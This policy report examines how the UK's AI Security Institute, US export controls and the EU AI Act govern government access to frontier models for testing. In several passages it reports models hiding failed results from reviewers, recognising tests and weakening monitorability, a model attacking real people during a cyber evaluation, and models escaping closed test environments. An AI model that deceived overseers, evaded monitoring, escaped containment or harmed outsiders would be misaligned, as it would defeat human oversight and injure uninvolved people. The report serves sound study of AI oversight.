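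The AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot stop or delay a release. It states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". A developer may postpone a launch because of AISI's findings, but that is the developer's decision, and the public may never hear of it.

### What the tests have found

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. They cite the annual report of the department that runs AISI. The companies have described some of the changes they made in response to the 2025 work. OpenAI received more than a dozen reports from AISI on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and changed some of its filters and rules as a result. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for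 its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after the government testers found a general way around them.

These results are useful, and the developers had missed the faults. But the total does not show how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many remained at launch. Much of the detail also comes from the companies, which choose the successes they describe.

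AISI's best-known finding concerns Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it became the first model to finish AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker who can try again does not need a high rate. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success.

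The Star reports that AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. That month, ministers cited the result in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter warning business leaders that AI models were becoming capable of work that had required rare expertise. Few governments could have based such a warning on their own tests, because Anthropic had restricted access to the model.

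Because AISI has tested many models in the same way, it can also measure how fast they improve. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that AISI had found the length of cyber task a model could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then are improving faster still. At a doubling time of five months, tasks become more than five times as long in a year, rather than almost three times. Testers therefore have to keep building harder tests, because once models regularly finish the 32-step attack, testers can no longer use it to tell which model is the most dangerous.

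AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026 and has since evaluated a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives some of the results from the second evaluation. The model hid failed results from reviewers. It missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could also read the chain of thought. More information would normally help a reviewer, but the reasoning may have contained excuses that the reviewing model accepted.

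GPT-6.2 Astra suspected that someone was examining it in 85% of runs, so a government with early access still has to deal with models that recognise tests. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release tests, several of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening. This affects developers' own safeguards as well as outside audits, because developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and reasoning.

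### What the capacity costs

Developers have little reason to give a government access to a model that it cannot test well. In 2025, AISI had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It advertised jobs for technical specialists that year at £65,000 to £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but far below what leading AI companies pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting top technical people despite its lower salaries. They call these staff its most critical asset and warn against spreading them over too many tasks.

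The government has since promised another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). AISI will get only part of this. Even the whole sum is between 1% and 2% of what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026.

A smaller country would not have to write all its own testing software. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it. Free software reduces the cost of running a test, but a government still needs access to the model and people who can design tests and judge the results.

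### The security incident of July 2026

Testing a dangerous ability can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Such an attack reaches its victims through software or services they already trust.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why the model did this. The researchers rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation, ran Mythos 5 in it repeatedly, and asked the model what the task allowed. As in the original incident, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar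 results.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat a model's misbehaviour as important evidence, rather than dismiss it as play-acting, even when its reasoning mentions a simulation. Their experiments support this, because the model carried out attacks that it said would harm people, and a sincere belief that nobody was real cannot explain that. However, a model's answer to a direct question may differ from whatever guided its actions during the task, so the experiments do not fully establish what it believed.

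The incident also shows that an outside tester needs secure facilities as well as good questions. The tester has to isolate the model and watch it closely enough to stop it. If that fails, the tester shares responsibility for any harm at home or abroad. AISI needed specialists to investigate afterwards and continued access to the model to repeat the experiment. A less experienced institute might not have recognised what had happened.

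Developers have had similar trouble. According to The Next Web, Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed. A company can investigate such an incident with full access to its own model, but a government tester may need the company's help to explain a failure in the government's own laboratory.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

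Tests run shortly before a model's release come too late to catch some risks, and by late 2026 AISI's directors were concerned about those risks. On 29 November they wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read two passages of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. The government then published the four-page letter, which AI Security Institute (2026) lists among its official correspondence.

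In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) told the prime minister that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They knew of no method that would ensure a model consistently does what its developers intend. They warned that as AI systems take over more of the development, progress could accelerate while people become less able to monitor those systems. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations".

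The letter was more cautious than some reports of it. The Straits Times attributes to the letter the claim that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in Byrne's transcript those are Burnham's own words. Burnham had just read out a passage in which the directors called it highly uncertain how far the process would go and whether AI could build more capable AI without people.

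The letter raises the question of what an outside government should inspect. AISI can measure the abilities of a model that a company lends it, but it cannot learn from that model how much of the company's research AI now does. Faisal reports that Anthropic put the share of its research and development led by AI at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. No outsider has audited either company's figure. An inspector would need the companies' internal records and a common definition of work that AI "led" to check them.

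AISI had written in October that risks were emerging earlier, during development. In response to the letter, Burnham proposed that independent experts be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, perhaps from inside the companies. But his government only asked companies to be transparent and to work with AISI on new standards, and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. It announced no new powers for AISI.

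### What institutes elsewhere have obtained

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help. Few have comparable access. The Star reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for testing, so the institutes of Japan, Singapore and France did not receive it.

Their public arrangements with developers have been more modest. In October 2025 Japan's institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on evaluation methods. In late 2024 the Singaporean government organised a test of four models, including ones from Anthropic and Meta, for cultural bias in Asian languages. The companies took part, but the models were already public. France's institute, INESIA, coordinates the work of existing state bodies. It has an advantage over the other two because Mistral, Europe's best-known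 developer of large models, is based in France.

The European Union has a much larger market than Britain, yet it waited longer for access. The Next Web reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only after months of talks. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. Market size evidently does not secure early access by itself. Britain's advantages probably include an early start, personal contact with the companies' leaders and a team whose findings the companies can use. For a country starting now, such a team is the easiest of these to copy, but building one takes several years.

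### Whether goodwill is enough

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access to it. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US government wanted to review new American models before AISI did. AISI regained its access after 17 days.

Critics saw this as proof of an old weakness. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that depends on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". He wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that the governing Labour Party should now keep its 2024 manifesto promise to introduce binding regulation for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, by contrast, expects Washington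 to treat its lead in AI increasingly as a security asset, and called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

The government replied that AISI still worked closely with companies, including Anthropic, and had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before. Supporters of the voluntary approach can also argue that cooperation gives an institute more than a legal order would. Their best evidence is the 2025 work on safeguards. A law can require a company to hand over a model and certain documents, but it is much harder to write one that makes engineers share an unfinished prototype, explain its weak points and discuss each attack with the testers during testing. Companies may also speak more freely to an institute that cannot fine them.

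Critics and supporters disagree partly because critics are talking about how reliable the access is and supporters about how deep it is. In most known cases of deep access, the developer stood to gain because it wanted to find the holes in its safeguards before criminals did. These cases are weak evidence of whether a company would be as open with a tester whose findings might prevent a launch. No one has shown that a legal duty to provide access would end cooperation, either. A law could require developers to provide each major model a fixed number of days before release and leave them free to offer more. The government could give the power to impose penalties to a separate regulator, so that AISI's staff would still come to the companies as testers.

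Such a law would make it harder for a company to choose to exclude AISI, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. It would be less effective against the White House's request, because a company facing both a British legal duty and American pressure could delay or cancel its British launch.

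## How the developer's home government can decide who inspects

A developer may need its own government's permission to let a foreign government test its model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export control law, which governs what companies may send abroad, to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. The department treated access to a model over the internet as an export. On that reading, an inspector in London or Brussels who sends a test question to a computer in the United States needs consent from both the US government and the developer.

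### How export law applies to a model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, under which companies need a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a company also makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States, because the release is treated as an export to that person's home country. A foreign inspector's visit to the developer's San Francisco offices could therefore require a licence, just as an inspection from abroad could.

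The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, can control an item by adding it to a published list that applies to every exporter. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, a confidential written notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular item. BIS sent such letters to Nvidia about products bound for China as recently as 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS head Jeffrey Kessler confirmed to a House committee in July that BIS does not need their formal approval to send a letter (S&P Global, 2026). The Commerce Department can therefore cut off foreign access by itself without publishing a rule.

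Mayer Brown's legal analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited in his letter to Anthropic. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export regulations also let the department's Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied the licence requirement to foreigners everywhere, including citizens of allied countries, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

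It is doubtful whether the law allows this. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS concluded that a customer who uses software on a remote computer, without receiving technology or source code, has not received an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. Someone who uses Fable 5 receives its replies but never sees its weights or code. According to the Harvard essay, Commerce could answer that replies are enough for "distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on a huge number of them. But the rule on deemed exports excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard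 to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's replies one.

These doubts mostly concern black-box access. According to the essay, access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology, so a government that asks for a copy of them gives Washington its best legal ground for refusing. Whether access to activations and gradients counts as a release is unsettled, but they reveal more of the model than replies do, and Commerce could probably defend a restriction on them more easily. The regulations exempt software that is already widely available, so a foreign government that downloads a published open-weight model is unlikely to need anyone's permission to inspect it.

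Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the directive a week later, which gave the court less reason to decide whether access is an export. Anthropic had complied on the day it received the letter, and negotiated instead of suing. As long as developers respond this way, the weakness of the legal argument for the directive does little to help an outside government.

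### The American review before release

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified method for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers of such models can give the US government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government can choose together. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence for developing or releasing models.

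Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. S&P Global describes them as a period before release, but the public may get the model much later than the partners do. The order does not mention foreign governments, so the best AISI can expect under it is to be one of those partners. AISI would then receive a model after the American review, and the US government would have a say in whether AISI received it at all.

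Testing in sequence also delays a model's release. A developer that gave the US government its full 30 days and then gave a foreign institute the four weeks that the EU's Code of Practice recommends would have to hold back a finished model for about 58 days. If both tested at once, the delay would be 30 days. A company racing its competitors therefore has a reason to shorten or skip the second test.

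The American review is voluntary, but companies that decline it may face restrictions. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that BIS could restrict the spread of models from companies that bypassed the process. HSF Kramer likewise concludes that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky not to take part. Taking part doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid controls, since Anthropic faced them even though it had given the government a preview of its models before release.

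Officials went over a draft of the framework with the companies on 4 August. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026), and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the finished version was still secret. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), citing Axios, reported that the review covers only closed models. Neither the threshold for review nor the terms of access are public, so a foreign government cannot tell which models it will have to wait for.

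### April to June: requests from Europe and an order from Washington

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, which it unveiled in April, to about 50 organisations. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* names Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia among them. They belonged to Project Glasswing, a programme for using the model to find and fix software flaws. AISI received the model for testing, but the EU's institutions did not.

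On 6 May Lucilla Sioli, director of the European Commission's AI Office, told a committee of the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not produced access. Anthropic had recently turned down a meeting with members of the Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the EU would obtain access if it needed to once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. LaCasse's article *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports these statements, along with an offer from OpenAI. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission in May to offer access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work.

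Osborne said the aim was to help Europe's institutions, utilities and other infrastructure defend themselves. A defender uses the model to look for flaws in its own systems, while an auditor looks for flaws in the model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, separates access for governments, independent evaluators and cyber defenders, and notes that the arguments about them have become mixed together. Much of the EU's campaign for Mythos was about defence, and a model supplied for that purpose may come without the internal documents or the helpful-only version that an auditor needs.

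In late May, senior Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to press Anthropic for access. Anthropic held that it needed clearance from Washington before giving foreign governments access, according to Quartz, which cites CNBC. Quartz also cites a Bloomberg report that Washington had blocked at least some of the company's earlier attempts to widen the programme on national security grounds. By this account, the US government was deciding who could use the model before the executive order or any export directive. Anthropic offered the EU access around 1 June and announced a wider release of Mythos on 2 June, the day Trump signed the order.

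On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. The company received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

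The parties disagree about whether the order was justified. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including competitors' products, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the demonstration. Kessler testified that the directive was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and said that such assessments were CAISI's job. But according to Anthropic, CAISI later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders cannot check whether CAISI had reached a different view in June.

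The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Who pulls the plug* (2026), points out that Anthropic was in an awkward position because it had described models of this class as exceptionally dangerous, then argued that the bypass revealed nothing that other models could not do. The two claims could both be true, because the danger lies in what the model can do without its safeguards, and the bypass may have unlocked very little of that. But officials who had heard the first claim understandably did not wait to examine the second.

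AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release. The directive covered all foreigners, including these British testers. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that it also covered cyber defenders in partner countries and foreign employees of American companies.

### When the June controls ended

Published dates for the end of the controls differ because the government and Anthropic lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June he wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, according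 to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The legal controls therefore lasted 18 days, and accounts that put their end in July probably use the date when public access returned.

Foreign partners did not get Mythos 5 back when the controls ended. On 30 June, Anthropic said it had restored the model for a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the US government about international partners. Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but it still consulted the government before letting foreigners use the model.

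In the same announcement, Anthropic promised US agencies expanded early access to major models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for government tests. None of these commitments extends to foreign governments, though the company wrote that it hoped the arrangement could become the start of a template for global coordination.

OpenAI was in a similar position. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that two White House offices had asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 at first to partners the government had approved. According to Mayer Brown, an unnamed developer, evidently OpenAI, confirmed the next day that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. The developer called this a short-term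 step. But in July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers. The White House described its arrangements as voluntary.

### September to November: Britain loses access and reportedly regains it

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that AISI had not received the model beforehand. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. Stan reported that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. Anthropic has not said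 publicly whether the US government asked it to leave AISI out or whether it decided to itself.

ENISA began testing the older Mythos 5 apparently on 10 September, about five months after the Commission first learned of Mythos Preview. This gave the EU access to the model around the time Britain lost access to Anthropic's next one.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the report to cover these three models. Politico quoted an unnamed senior US official as saying this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". An unnamed British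 official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

The same official's description is consistent with foreign testing before release, provided the Americans test first. AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra may be an example. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* includes an on-the-record statement about that test from the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government.

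The effect on AISI also depended on the kind of release. Anyone could use Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna once they were public, so AISI lost only its chance to report faults before launch and any special access that customers do not get. But only selected organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so AISI could not query it.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed course. According to Reuters' account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give AISI models before release without getting into trouble with the administration. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the reversal followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and also covered Google DeepMind.

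Politico's report of the request and the Telegraph's report of its reversal came 17 days apart. The period without access was longer for Mythos 5.1, which had been out for 40 days when the Telegraph's story appeared. Butcher writes that a White House order in September prompted Anthropic to hold that model back. But Politico reported a request, not an order, and Anthropic had released the model more than three weeks before that report. Officials may have asked earlier in private, or Anthropic may have anticipated what they wanted.

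AISI has since evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which is some evidence that the institute can again access the newest American models, although it may have tested Astra only after release. It is unclear whether AISI or any EU body tested Anthropic's November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, before release.

| Model and 2026 release | AISI | EU bodies | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April, selected organisations | Tested it | No access by late May | AISI's published results; Sioli's testimony |
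| Fable 5, 9 June, public | Tested the safeguards before release | Unclear | Anthropic's statement |
| Mythos 5, 9 June, selected partners | Tested it by July | ENISA began testing in September | AISI's investigation; press reports on ENISA |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September, US organisations | No access before release; reportedly regained in October | ENISA had no access in mid-September | Anthropic's announcement; de Zoete; unnamed sources for the reversal |
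| GPT-6 Astra, September, public | Tested it before release | Unclear | Cabinet Office statement |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, 22 September, public | Reportedly no early access | Unclear | Unnamed US and British officials |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November | Unclear | Unclear | None found on testing before release |

### Whether the restrictions make Americans safer

The administration says it wants to go first so that it can secure US systems before partners receive a new model, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A model that finds unknown software flaws gives whoever has it first a chance to repair or exploit them. HSF Kramer cites an Associated Press report that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems. Washington would reasonably want to fix those before even a friendly foreign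 agency could run the same search.

Each additional tester also gives spies another target. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. The risk of theft is a reason to be careful about access, but a weak reason to exclude AISI in particular, because a thief who wanted the weights would usually have to break into the company whether or not AISI was testing. American officials could argue more strongly from the July incident, in which a model AISI was testing attacked people outside the test, but American companies have had similar failures.

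Other explanations for the American position have less to do with security. The Next Web points out that, if Keegan McBride is right about how Washington sees its lead in AI, Washington could see a network of foreign institutes with early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. In July 2026, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* described the administration as judging allies by how much they help the United States win the AI race. If the administration grants access as a reward to allies, AISI will not get it through better security alone.

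Supporters of foreign testing can point to findings that Americans have used. After AISI disclosed on 4 August that agents running on Mythos 5 had tried to hack real targets, US Representative Greg Casar cited the finding in a letter, published by his office, that demanded answers from Anthropic about its security incidents. AISI's earlier work had also led American companies to repair safeguards that protect their American customers. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, a US government that relies only on CAISI gets a less thorough test of American models than it could have had from AISI at no charge.

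Some American security experts opposed the June directive for a related reason. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) describes a letter, led by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, whose signatories argued that losing the model hurt defenders more than attackers. They added that other leading models had the same weakness Amazon had found. Americans also depend on software maintained by people abroad, who could not use Fable 5 to check it while the directive was in force. The experts were defending access for people who use a model to protect their systems, so their argument applies only indirectly to government inspectors.

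The security argument is a much stronger case for giving American agencies a head start than for refusing foreign inspectors access. Once those agencies have had time to find and repair flaws in their own systems, a test by AISI adds little danger and may find something they missed. The reported reversal in October suggests that the administration did not regard Britain's exclusion as essential. It may decide differently about countries whose institutes have less to offer or whose relations with Washington are worse.

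### What a foreign government can do about it

Disputes that do not involve an outside government can also disrupt its access. Before the June directive, Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon over the company's refusal to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a supply chain risk, and a federal judge found that the government's measures appeared designed to punish it. Mishcon de Reya argues that a domestic quarrel in the United States would be enough to cut off foreign users, though it does not claim that this dispute caused the directive.

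Members of Congress have questioned the method too. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office to Lutnick, called the directive a significant new use of export controls that raised questions for the whole American AI industry. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies. A published rule would at least show foreign governments when they need a licence, and Congress or BIS could write an exemption for allies' testing institutes.

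RUSI expects the restrictions to push other countries towards building their own models or adopting open-weight ones. British defence companies, including BAE Systems, have announced plans for a domestic frontier model. Adopting open-weight models is quicker, and governments can inspect them without foreign consent, but many of the most popular ones come from China, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones. A government that switches to them can examine the models its own hospitals and ministries use, but still can't examine the closed American models that might be used to attack those institutions.

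A government that wants to keep testing American models could ask developers to promise to resist orders to cut off its access. RUSI cites Microsoft, which has told European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. A similar clause in a testing agreement would commit the developer to challenge an order with a weak legal basis, which Anthropic chose not to do in June. But lawsuits are slow. Legion filed its case 11 days after the directive, and the controls ended a week later. A foreign institute with three weeks to test a model before its release could lose all of that time before a judge heard the case.

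## Laws that let a government demand inspection of a foreign model

A government can make inspection a legal condition of doing business in its market instead of relying on a developer's goodwill. The European Union has gone furthest. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer, test its model, order the model off the market and fine the developer if it refuses. By early December 2026, the Commission was publicly known to have used only its power to demand information.

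The Act applies to any developer that places a "general-purpose AI model", roughly a foundation model, on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Developers of the most capable models, those "with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the year between, its AI Office held technical compliance dialogues with developers, according to *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a Commission explainer. The AI Office still prefers these talks, but may use its formal powers when they are not enough.

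### From a request for documents to a fine

Formal enforcement normally starts with an information request. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the Commission ask for the technical documentation developers must keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. The Commission must state the request's purpose, a deadline and the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

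The AI Office can also test the model directly. Article 92 of the EU AI Act permits an evaluation when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can investigate a systemic risk without first requesting information, but it must consult a board of member states' representatives before either kind of evaluation. The Commission may then request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

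That wording does not specify how much access inspectors get. The Commission settled much of that question in July with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access may include the model's weights, the computers that host it and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". It may also include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", meaning the developer. On paper, this gives inspectors at least as much access to the model as the highest of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed. If a company's own staff use a version of the model without safeguards, the Commission can ask for that version too. The list does not mention training data, so the Commission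 would probably have to request details of it under Article 91.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the inspectors do, which helps keep the test questions secret.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Before appointing them, it must consider any contracts they had with a developer in the previous 12 months. The developer can object that an expert is not independent, but cannot veto the appointment.

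A European order for deep access could conflict with American law. Access to a model's weights is probably an export under US rules, so a company without a US licence might have to break either US or EU law. The implementing regulation contains no exception for this case, though the Commission can extend a deadline if the developer gives good reasons. Testing through an API would reduce the risk but not remove it, since in June the US Commerce Department treated even ordinary use by foreigners as an export.

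If the Commission finds a problem, *Article 93* (European Commission edition) lets it request that the developer comply with the basic duties, reduce a risk, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model. It can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". An AI Office without the staff to evaluate a model would therefore struggle to request such measures. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

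*Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, sets the maximum fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Refusing access to a model carries the same maximum fine as breaking the Act's other rules, so a developer hiding a serious problem does not save money by keeping inspectors out. But it may still choose to be fined for refusing access rather than be fined and have its model publicly found to be dangerous.

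Fining a developer takes time because the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, and the developer can later ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears, on an initial review, to have broken the Act.

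### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information". Mätzler infers from them that the Office expected developers to have checked which rules applied to their models, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

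Later requests concerned the summer's security incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the Office's requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

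By late November the Commission had asked further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, a trend that AISI has measured in its own tests. The answers come from the companies, and without access to logs or to the models, the AI Office has little means of telling whether a company has counted every incident.

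The Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such proceedings can lead to a fine, but the Commission can test a model without opening them. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, which implies it had not demanded access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models over the incidents. There is no public sign that it has formally evaluated any other developer's model either.

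By then, more than three months had passed since the first requests, and both companies had replaced the models involved in the summer incidents with newer ones. Inspecting the older models could still be worthwhile, because the Commission wants to know whether the companies' safety procedures work, and those procedures carry over from one model to the next.

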